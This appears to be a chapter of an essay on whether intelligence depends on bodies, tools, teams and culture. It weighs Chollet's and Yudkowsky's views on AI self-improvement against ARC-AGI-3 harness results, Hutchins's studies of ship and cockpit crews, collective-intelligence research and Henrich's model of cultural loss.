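In his best-known illustration, Chollet asked whether a newly created human brain, put into an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use the animal's eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He argued that a human brain has built-in assumptions about its body, such as hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and that it needs these assumptions to start controlling a body at all.

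In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky returned to his coin example. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, or it might be like a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner also starts at 0.73, but it can revise that estimate as it sees more flips.

We can work out how slowly it would do so. Suppose the real coin lands heads 7% of the time. After 1,000 flips with 70 heads, the learner's estimate is

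(72 + 70 + 1)/(98 + 1,000 + 2) = 143/1,100 = 13%

A learner with no built-in bias would already be at about 7.1%. After 10,000 flips, the biased learner has come down to 7.7%. So a strong assumption about the body can delay learning for a long time without preventing it.

Yudkowsky thought it was an empirical question which kind of learner the human brain is, and he doubted that the answer mattered much. He argued that people at a console could use their general intelligence to learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. They could also use machine learning to work out how to control the arms, perhaps with Chollet's own Keras library. He imagined a "MotorCortex Zero" that practised for three days on randomly generated bodies and could then quickly learn to control any body of that class.

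Roboticists have since done something close to this. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, generated about 1,000 robot bodies by computer, with varying shapes and joints. They used random subsets of these bodies to train walking policies, which are programs that turn what a robot senses into movements. Training on more bodies helped a policy generalise far more than extra data from the same bodies did. The best policy, trained on the full set, could control bodies it had never encountered without further training, including two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the two-legged Unitree H1.

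This result counts against the strong reading of the octopus example, on which a controller is permanently tied to the body it first learned to control. But the task was only walking, and all the bodies were rigid machines with legs, which differ from one another much less than a human differs from an octopus. The researchers also had to supply the thousand bodies and the simulator. A controller trained on only one body may still fail on another.

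Chollet's "few days" still holds as a point about time. An animal that needs a month to learn to feed itself will starve before it learns. A robot policy training in simulation has no such deadline, but how much that helps depends on how much of the task people can simulate.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, showed how much surroundings can change a measured ability. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the goal is and what each action does, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

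The two results came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations when they would otherwise outgrow the space available. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

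| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a big difference in the left-hand column and almost none in the right-hand one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness's best run.

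OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely reason, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra also support this explanation.

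In the museum comparison, Astra is in Otto's position with the Standard harness and closer to Inga's with the adapter. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games. It mostly gives the model continued access to its own earlier work, which OpenAI says its models learn to rely on during training. It is therefore reasonable to treat the 62.7% as the score of Astra with part of its normal memory removed, rather than the 99.9% as the score of Astra with outside help. Choosing between these descriptions is much like choosing between Clark's view and Adams and Aizawa's.

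Both scores date from the same day, so the gap between them isn't progress over time. The harness doesn't explain the whole result either. Sol scored 38.3% with both settings switched on, far below Astra's score in the adapter, although the two models played different sets of games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

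The result poses problems for both sides of the debate about self-improvement. The surroundings mattered a lot, as Chollet would expect, since changing them raised the score by more than 35 points without any change to the model. But people wrote the adapter, not Astra, and with the score already at 99.9%, this test can't show how much a better adapter might add.

### From dependence to a ceiling

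Performance drops when the pendulum legs, the rotation button, the notebook or the stored reasoning is removed. This supports the dependence premise, but the argument for a ceiling also requires the limit premise, that a system can't greatly improve its surroundings by its own work.

The limit premise is already false for small software tools, because a model can write them itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. While playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes. It then added one for combat and one for predicting the patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

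Astra made its little programs inside a sandbox that people had built, on computers that other people had manufactured, and the game quickly showed it whether a prediction was right. A sceptic can accept all these programs and still deny that Astra could do the same for a chip factory or a biology laboratory, where a redesign takes years and results come back slowly. The premise may be most plausible where the surroundings consist largely of other people, as they do for a sailor on the ship's navigation team that Edwin Hutchins studied, who can't rewrite his crewmates' knowledge the way he can redraw a chart.

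## Problem-solving spread across crews, teams and institutions

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive psychologist with long experience of ocean navigation, began watching US Navy crews at work in 1980. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which became the best-known study of distributed cognition, describes how the crew of a helicopter carrier he called the *Palau* navigated San Diego harbour in the early 1980s, before GPS was in general use. Hutchins argued that a crew with its charts and instruments can have cognitive abilities that none of its members has.

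### Fixing a ship's position

Near the shore, the *Palau*'s crew worked out the ship's position about every three minutes. The reviewers Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise the book and the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A crew member announces over the intercom that it is time for a fix. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, look through telescopic sights at three landmarks chosen in advance. They read each landmark's direction from a scale linked to the gyrocompass, which points to true north.
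2. They report the readings over the intercom, and a recorder on the bridge writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter sets each reading on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship should be somewhere on that line.
4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water. Senior crew members compare the fix with radar and other evidence, and then advise on steering.

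Two bearing lines are enough to give a position. Navigators plot a third to expose mistakes, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*. Three accurate lines cross in a tiny triangle, and a wrong one makes the triangle bigger. A one-degree error in the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away moves its line by about 65 metres.

When a crew fixes its ship's position, several people share the work of turning the view of the harbour into a point on the chart. The bearing taker sees the lighthouse but can treat its bearing as three digits to read out, and the plotter turns those digits back into a direction without having looked at the lighthouse.

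Seifert and Hutchins report, though, that a single navigator does the work for most of a voyage. A team takes over near port because the task may then be too much for one person, who would have to look out on both sides of the ship, draw lines and check them, all within three minutes. A machine with several cameras and a fast processor would not have that problem.

Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they observed, but the navigation teams corrected virtually all the errors themselves. One reason is that sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Some ships also have an evaluator, who watches the work without doing any of it. This leaves one fewer person to do the work, but it gives someone time to notice whether the result matches the world outside.

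Mistakes also help to train new members. In one case, a ship was west of its harbour at noon, and a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. He measured four hours' sailing from the harbour, which left no time for the return. If the ship was already one hour out, for example, it could go west for only another hour and a half, because the return would take two and a half hours. An experienced sailor saw what the novice was doing and told him that they couldn't get home on time that way.

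Part of the team's organisation exists because experienced sailors leave and novices replace them. An AI system that can copy a skill exactly has less need for this kind of apprenticeship. It would still need a way to catch its own errors, and a second copy with the same blind spots would be poor at finding them.

### When the gyrocompass failed

On one of the voyages Hutchins recorded, an engineering breakdown knocked out the *Palau*'s gyrocompass as the ship was entering harbour. The bearing takers could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, but the plotter needed its direction from true north. The crew had to calculate that direction for each landmark:

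true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The relative bearing is the angle from the bow to a landmark, and the heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north. If a landmark is 40° to the right of the bow, the compass reads 345°, and the corrections are 3° and 14°, the total is 402°. Subtracting 360° gives a true bearing of 42°.

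The sums for three landmarks take nine additions if the crew does each one from scratch. But the last three terms are the same for every landmark while the ship holds its heading. Adding those terms first takes two additions, and adding the result to each relative bearing takes three more, for a total of five.

The crew had no efficient method at first. It worked out more than sixty lines without the gyrocompass, and its routine became stable only after about half of them. The plotter and recorder came to share the arithmetic in a way that used the saving. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, says this was just the sort of solution we would hope a designer could produce, but that nobody designed the division of labour. It emerged as each person adjusted to what his own job seemed to require. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its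 members did.

This is a small example of a group improving itself without a plan. It is good evidence that we can't always explain a team's abilities by looking for a clever person in it. It is weaker evidence that only a group could have found the solution, because someone with time to write out the formula would see the repeated terms almost at once. The sailors were each handling part of the sum while the ship was moving.

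### How a cockpit remembers

Hutchins applied the same approach to airliners. A wing shaped for fast flight can't hold an aircraft up at low speed, so pilots extend panels called slats and flaps to change its shape before landing. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, and getting these speeds wrong can be fatal.

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 looks up its speeds for approach and landing. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet. For a weight of 121,600 pounds, the pilot uses the 122,000-pound card, which gives a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, a minimum of 177 with only the slats extended, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees.

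One pilot props up the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots slide small markers, known as speed bugs, to those speeds on their airspeed dials. Later, when the needle nears a marker, the flying pilot calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever. Neither has to recall a speed such as 177, because they can see the needle approaching the marker.

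Pilots also use the markers in ways that nobody planned. One marker is about ten knots wide at its base, so if the needle points at any part of it, a pilot can tell that the speed is within five knots of the target. The engineers chose that width to make the marker easy to find without hiding too much of the scale.

Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to set the approach speeds. He argues that the markers are part of the cockpit's memory and do not improve the pilots' own memories. With the markers, he says, the pilots have the easier job of comparing positions on a dial.

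The statistician Cosma Shalizi was unconvinced by this way of talking in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, his 1998 review of Hutchins's book. He argued that the chart is an external representation used by the senior navigator, not an internal one belonging to the ship. He could assign every representation aboard the *Palau* to a particular sailor, whereas a person's idea isn't located in any particular nerve cell. He thought the team might just be an unusual environment for ordinary individual thinkers.

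Shalizi's objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the speed card, but we can still learn from Hutchins's method. We would learn little about whether the pilots will set the flaps correctly by testing their memories in an empty room, because much of the procedure depends on the card, the dials and the spoken checks.

The people and objects in such a system can also change without the system losing its ability. Some cockpit crews use a printed table and a grease pencil, while others look up the speeds on a flight computer's display.

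### Knowing who knows what

People can't look inside each other's memories the way pilots can look at the card. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term *transactive memory* for the shared system by which a group stores knowledge in different people and knows whom to ask. In a couple, one partner may remember birthdays while the other remembers how to fix the boiler, so each can use more knowledge than either has memorised.

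Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested this in 1991 with 118 people who had been dating someone for at least three months. They paired some people with their own partners and others with strangers, and asked each pair to memorise facts on various subjects without talking. When the pairs could divide up the subjects as they liked, couples remembered more than strangers did. When the researchers told each person which subjects to learn, couples remembered less than strangers did.

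A plausible explanation is that the couples already had an efficient division of labour and the instructions disrupted it. The result shows that how much a group knows can depend on its members' history together, even if their individual memories are equally good. It also suggests why a group can become less capable when one member leaves, since the others may no longer know where to find what they need.

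A single machine system with a good search index doesn't need to learn which colleague remembers a fact. But it still needs access to the fact, and an index of written records won't find what an engineer knows but has never written down.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical general factor, often called *g*. In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have a similar factor, named *c* for collective intelligence.

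The two studies involved 699 people in groups of two to five. Their tasks included solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements together and negotiating over limited resources. The first factor explained 43% of the variation in scores among the 40 groups in the first study, and 44% among the 152 groups in the second.

Those percentages need some interpretation. If a group does *k* tasks and the average correlation between scores on any two of them is *r*, the first factor explains roughly

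(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

of the variation. With five tasks and an average correlation of 0.28, that comes to 42%. With no correlation at all, it would still come to 20%, and chance would push it higher in a small sample. So a figure of 43% indicates a moderate tendency for groups to be good at several things.

The factor, *c*, also predicted how well groups did on a further task, such as playing draughts against a computer. It was only weakly related to members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

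Researchers later disagreed about how much of this was new. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta published three studies with 312 people in all and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the claim about turn-taking. That same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from earlier studies and found little support for a single general factor. They suggested that some of the correlations might arise because certain groups made little effort on any of the tasks.

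Christoph Riedl and colleagues replied in 2021 with a much larger analysis, which combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. Riedl's colleagues included Woolley and her earlier co-author Thomas Malone, and much of the data came from their own research programme, so the analysis does less to settle the disagreement than a large study by outsiders would.

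Some groups are probably better than others across a range of tasks, though researchers still disagree about how much of the difference their members' intelligence explains. But a general factor in group performance only compares groups with each other. We can't use it to determine whether a group is better than its best member, or whether one person with more time could do the same work.

### When more people add little

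Some groups do worse than their members could do separately. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner described this with an equation in which a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus the losses from faulty process, such as poor coordination or lost motivation.

Four people brainstorming alone usually produce more different ideas in total than four people brainstorming together, even though the task seems ideal for groups. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe tested several explanations for this. In one experiment they put people in separate rooms and used lights to show when somebody else was speaking. Having to wait their turn reduced people's output to about the level of a real group.

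Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers spread that candidate's good points among different members, most groups chose someone else. The members mostly discussed facts they already shared.

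These results support Yudkowsky's suspicion that human brains combine inefficiently. Much of the inefficiency comes from people having to speak one at a time and not knowing what others have left out. A machine whose parts exchange information quickly might avoid some of this inefficiency. That would give it an advantage over a committee, but wouldn't by itself give it any knowledge the committee lacked.

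### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky's own example was the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a crowd on the internet. Microsoft hosted the game, which lasted four months and 62 moves. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Usually after a day of discussion, anyone could vote on the crowd's next move, and the crowd played the move with the most votes.

Four young advisers, Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, recommended moves to the voters and explained them. Krush, who was 15, became especially important because she worked closely with strong players on the forum and gathered their analysis. On move 10 the World played an idea of hers, new to top-level chess, that led to a very complicated position. Kasparov later said that he put more effort into this game than into any other.

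Kasparov also relied on more than his own brain. He could use a chess computer, as his opponents could, and he could read their discussions on the public forum while keeping his own plans private. Near the end, the World's organisation broke down. Krush's recommendation for move 58 didn't appear in time, and the voters chose a move she had not recommended. One participant claimed to have cheated in an earlier vote. It is unclear how much these problems affected the result, since the World may already have been losing.

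The game does support Yudkowsky's narrower claim. Fifty thousand people didn't produce anything like fifty thousand times one player's chess ability, and one exceptional player, Kasparov, beat them. But most of the voters were far weaker than he was, so the result doesn't show that a group must be worse than an individual of similar talent.

It may even show the opposite for the losing side. Michael Nielsen's 2011 book *Reinventing Discovery* uses the same game as an example of successful collective intelligence, because the World played much better than its individual members probably would have against Kasparov. The two readings are compatible, since the forum helped thousands of people combine useful ideas, but not well enough to beat the world's best player.

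### The right unit, and what one system could take over

Whether to measure the individual or the group depends on what we want to know. We should test individuals to choose a bearing taker, but look at the whole team and its instruments to know whether the *Palau* will run aground. The same goes for larger institutions. Shalizi observes that an ordinary American town runs hospitals, schools, banks and utilities at once, although running any one of them to the same standard would have taken all the attention of an able Roman governor. He attributes most of the difference to mass literacy, backed by better administrative techniques and tools such as files and standard forms.

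None of this shows that the work has to remain spread across many people. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether we picture a machine as a hundred agents or one, if it behaves coherently from the outside. He is right about the calculations aboard the *Palau*, since a GPS receiver now finds a ship's position with no bearing takers, recorder or plotter.

The receiver still relies on satellites that other people built and launched, and on ground stations that keep their signals accurate. It has taken over the crew's calculations by depending on a much larger organisation elsewhere. A self-improving system could likewise replace a research team and still need the factories and power stations that the team relied on.

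Markets are a harder case for the idea that one system could take over everything. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge that no central planner has. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people across the world use less of it without needing to know why. A faster computer could do more with the prices and reports it receives, but it can't use what a factory manager knows and hasn't told anyone. The obstacle is access to information, which better sensors or more cooperative people could improve.

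The evidence from crews and teams supports the dependence premise much better than the limit premise. It gives no reason to think a well-integrated system couldn't do the work of the ten or so people who navigated the *Palau*. That point doesn't extend to the chart they used, which relied on knowledge that surveyors and sailors had built up over centuries.

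## How culture accumulates knowledge beyond any one mind

None of the sailors aboard the *Palau* could have surveyed the harbour or invented the gyrocompass alone. Like everyone else, they relied on cumulative culture.

Michael Tomasello compared the way culture accumulates to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from slipping back. Invention turns the wheel forward, and faithful learning is the catch. He thought faithful learning was the rarer of the two, since other apes also invent things but seldom build on one another's inventions.

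This is probably the best evidence for the dependence premise. A mind that started without the knowledge culture has accumulated would fall far short of a modern engineer. To support the limit premise, a sceptic also has to explain why one mind that already has that knowledge couldn't keep adding to it alone.

### A poisonous root

One of Joseph Henrich's best-known examples is bitter cassava, or manioc, a root crop that releases cyanide. His 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them.

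Boiling cassava is enough to remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate stomach trouble, so a cook could easily decide that the rest of the process is a waste of time. But the remaining cyanide does its damage over years, and by then nobody would connect a swollen thyroid with a skipped step. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning was still a problem in parts of the continent centuries later.

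The cook needs tradition because her own trial and error would give her an answer too late. But a chemist with a cyanide test could find out fairly quickly which steps matter. The test is also a product of culture, but once the chemist has it, she doesn't need generations of cooks to repeat the experiment.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can pass on a technique without knowing why it works, but points out that this is safe only while the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out, people may be unable to adapt the method unless they know the reason for each step.

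### Better wheels, same understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without anyone understanding it. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. The students tried to arrange the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre sloping track as quickly as possible. Only two things affect its speed. Weights close to the axle let the wheel spin up faster, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start.

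The students worked in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five trials, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. After the trials, each student predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on a student's last trial rose from 123.6 metres an hour at the start of the chain to 145.7 at the end. The fastest possible speed was about 154. The average test score hardly changed, going from 4.6 to 4.5 out of ten.

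In another 14 chains, the students also wrote down a theory for the next person, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got one that was irrelevant. The theories also narrowed what students tried. Those who read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they learned less about how unbalanced wheels perform.

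The experiment shows that a design can get much better without its makers understanding it any better, but not that this takes several minds. All 140 students were in chains of five, so the researchers couldn't compare them with anyone who had 25 trials alone. One person who timed every run and kept the better arrangement might do just as well. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, an experiment on making baskets, people who worked alone also refined their designs over repeated attempts.

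### Copying or reasoning?

In a rival account from 2010, Steven Pinker argued that humans live in a "cognitive niche", in which they get the better of plants and animals by reasoning about cause and effect, and that language and cooperation let them share the results. François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argued in 2020 that the main driver of cumulative technology is technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects will act on one another. On their view, a learner watching a toolmaker has to work out what the toolmaker is doing, and copying alone would teach her little.

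The wheel experiment is weaker evidence against this view than it appears. The students tended to put the extra weight where it would help the wheel start, so they had some useful intuitions even if their explicit theories were poor. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that their schooling had already taught them basic physics, and that experiments of this kind have little in common with making a poisoned arrow and hunting with it. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, a second study with the same set-up found that understanding did help improve performance.

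Both accounts are probably right about different technologies. A person can work out how to weave a basket by examining a discarded one, but can't tell from a piece of baked cassava that it sat for two days before it was baked.

If Pinker is right, a self-improving AI would get more out of the same inherited knowledge as its reasoning improved, whereas if Henrich is right, it would mostly need many trials and a reliable way to keep the successes. Neither account implies that a single system couldn't have what it needs.

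### Why a small society can lose skills

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled the collective brain mathematically, though he didn't yet call it that. He wanted to explain why people in Tasmania seemed to have lost useful skills. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had hundreds more. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. From about 3,500 years ago, they found no bone tools.

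Henrich assumed that Tasmanians were as clever as anyone else. In his model, *N* people learn a skill, and each tries to copy the most skilled person. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount *a*. Results also vary, with a spread *b*, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied, through luck or a successful experiment. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for extreme values.

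The change in average skill from one generation to the next then follows in three steps:

1. In a group of *N* people, the best is on average *b* ln *N* above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Bigger groups have better best members.
2. Everyone copies that person, and the most common result is *a* below her.
3. Because of the long upper tail, the average result is higher than the most common one, by 0.577*b*. (The number 0.577 is Euler's constant.)

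Adding these up gives

change in mean skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

so skill grows only if

*N* > exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

The ratio *a*/*b* measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The table shows the number of learners at which a skill holds steady, and how far that number falls if people halve the copying loss *a* while the spread *b* stays the same.

| *a*/*b* | Learners needed | Learners needed with half the loss |
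|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 7 |
| 7 | 616 | 19 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 51 |

A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while its easier ones go on improving. A skill with *a* = 8 and *b* = 1 gains about 0.9 per generation with 4,000 learners, but loses about 0.5 with 1,000. A skill with *a* = 5 and the same *b* improves with either number of learners, though more slowly with 1,000. Henrich thought this fitted Tasmania, where stone tools got somewhat better as bone tools disappeared. He estimated that about 800 Tasmanians could learn a given skill from each other, which by his formula would sustain skills with an *a*/*b* ratio of up to about 7.3.

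Someone may well have reinvented what was missing, but the model also explains how it could have been lost again. If too few people were there to learn from her, their copies would have been worse than her original, and the copies of those copies worse again.

Henrich considered whether the missing tools weren't worth having in Tasmania. He compared the island with Tierra del Fuego, a colder place at the tip of South America where people also lived largely on seals and shellfish. The Fuegians had nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and they made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step procedure that used seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

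### The dispute about population size

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether larger populations have more kinds of tool. They counted the kinds used to get food from the sea in ten societies in Oceania, where the sea makes it fairly clear who belongs to which population. Larger populations tended to have more, though the relationship was loose. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19, fewer than Tikopia had with 1,500.

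Vaesen, Collard and colleagues challenged both the model and the evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the most skilled person in the group. Vaesen's earlier simulations had found no link between population size and skill when learners copy their parents or the most common behaviour.

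Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the history. Bone points are the only kind of artefact that we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. On this reading, they gave up bone points for some reason other than forgetting how.

Vaesen and colleagues then looked for studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation, such as environmental risk, and found eight. Two of them, Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 food-producing societies, supported an effect of population size, while the other six didn't. Neither of the two supporting studies had controlled for specialisation, which tends to be greater in larger societies and could produce more complex tools by itself, since a full-time blacksmith,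 for example, gets more practice.

Henrich, Boyd and seven others replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, with a good answer about parents. Henrich's 2004 paper had already covered the case where learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole formula by *p*, which slows change but doesn't alter the number of learners needed. The effect vanishes only if nobody ever learns from anyone better than their parents. Henrich and colleagues cited evidence that foragers usually learn first from their parents and later from experts. Aka boys in central Africa, for example, learn from great elephant hunters.

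Henrich and colleagues' answer about the six negative studies is less satisfying. They said that the relevant number is how many people exchange information, which a census doesn't measure if neighbouring groups are in constant contact. This is true, and it was part of the theory from the start. But it makes the theory harder to test in the field, and it also weakens favourable studies based on headcounts. They left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

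Experiments can isolate the effect of having more people to learn from, because the researcher decides who can learn from whom. In a 2013 experiment by Derex and others, groups of different sizes saw how to make a simple tool and a complex, more rewarding one on a computer. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool and fall back on the simple one. In an experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, participants passed skills such as knot-tying down ten generations, and those who could learn from five predecessors did better than those who could learn from one. An earlier study with paper aeroplanes found no effect of group size, perhaps because the task was too easy.

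*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that culture accumulates more readily in groups that are larger or only partly connected. Less contact can help because it lets separate groups try different approaches before they compare results. If everyone sees the first success, they may all copy it.

Henrich and colleagues also describe a case outside the laboratory, in Tonga, where the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women trying to learn an old weaving technique. Their skills roughly followed the distribution in Henrich's model, and Bell's estimates of *a* and *b* suggested that a group could easily lose such a technique if its teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this one after Europeans arrived, and the women could begin to reconstruct it because a museum had kept a tattered specimen.

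The experiments suggest that the mechanism is probably real, but the field evidence is too mixed to show how much of human history it explains, and Tasmania is a doubtful example. The mechanism matters more to the context argument than Tasmania does, because it gives a specific reason why a small group might stall.

### Children without a culture

Chollet wrote that children who grow up in the wild effectively become animals and can no longer acquire language when they return to civilisation, though he admitted that the evidence was scarce.

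The evidence from children who grew up in isolation is poor. Many of the old stories about children raised by wolves come from unreliable witnesses, and the better-documented children had usually suffered hunger or abuse as well as isolation. Some may have had disabilities from birth, which could even be why their parents abandoned them. Genie's father kept her tied up in a bedroom for most of her life, until the authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970 at the age of 13. She then learned many words but never normal grammar. Isabelle, an American girl, spent her first six years shut away with a mother who couldn't hear or speak, but within about two years of getting out she was talking much like other children. These cases suggest that early experience matters a lot for language, but we can't use them to separate the effects of lacking culture from those of everything else that had happened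 to the children.

In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted for the sake of argument that the children didn't develop, but explained it differently. The part of the brain that handles vision doesn't develop well without light, yet nobody concludes that light contains the instructions for seeing. Every human ancestor grew up with light, so there was no selection pressure for a visual system that could wire itself up in the dark. Yudkowsky thinks that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, humans would very likely have evolved a way around the problem.

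He argues that the same goes for culture. Human children have always had people around them, so their development could evolve to depend on it. Their failure to develop alone therefore doesn't tell us how much of their intelligence came from outside. It also doesn't tell us whether someone could design a mind that doesn't need the same upbringing, since engineers routinely build with steel even though no animal evolved steel bones.

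This is a good reply to an argument from feral children, but it only removes a piece of evidence and doesn't show that the outside contribution is small. We know from the cassava example that it isn't small for ordinary skills.

### A language from almost nothing

Nicaragua provides better evidence about what children can do without an inherited language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people there lived apart from one another and communicated with their families through home signs, gestures that each household had made up. Then a new school in Managua brought dozens of deaf children together, and hundreds within a few years. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish and lip-reading, but the children began to sign to each other in the playground and on the buses.

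The first children pooled their gestures into a shared system. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s learned it and made it more regular. In a study published in 2004, Ann Senghas and colleagues compared how signers of different ages described a cartoon in which a cat tumbles down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear and gestured as they spoke usually showed the tumbling and the descent in one movement, and so did many of the oldest signers. Younger signers more often used one sign for the tumbling and another for the descent. Breaking an event into parts lets people recombine them in new sentences, as speakers of any language can.

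Within a few cohorts, children had created a rich language that nobody had taught them. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that human abilities come mostly from what earlier generations pass down. These children had inherited very little, so their own minds must have supplied much of the language's structure. But they also needed other children to sign with, including younger ones who learned the system and changed it. Deaf children who could sign only with their hearing families got no further than home signs.

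Culture includes more than language. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied adult home signers in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money but had never learned a list of counting words. They couldn't reliably match the number of objects in two groups if there were more than three. These adults hadn't invented counting for themselves, even though the people around them could count.

### A population of one

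If each hermit in a line teaches one successor, *N* in Henrich's formula is 1, its logarithm is zero, and skill changes by −*a* + 0.577*b* in each generation. This change is a loss for any skill that is at all hard to pass on, so the line would soon keep only the skills that each hermit could work out for himself.

The result depends on the losses as much as on the number of hermits. If a hermit's notes were so good that his successor could copy him perfectly, *a* and *b* would both be zero. The successor would lose nothing, but he wouldn't improve unless he tried something new, because improvement in this model comes from variation.

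If he is good enough at that, the hermits can advance. Henrich allows for skills so simple that learners usually end up better than the person they copied. In that case *a* is negative, and even one learner at a time can make progress. He thought this was rare among humans, because people find the obvious improvements within a few generations and only the difficult ones remain. The two sides disagree about how rare it would be for a much better reasoner, so the model can't settle their dispute.

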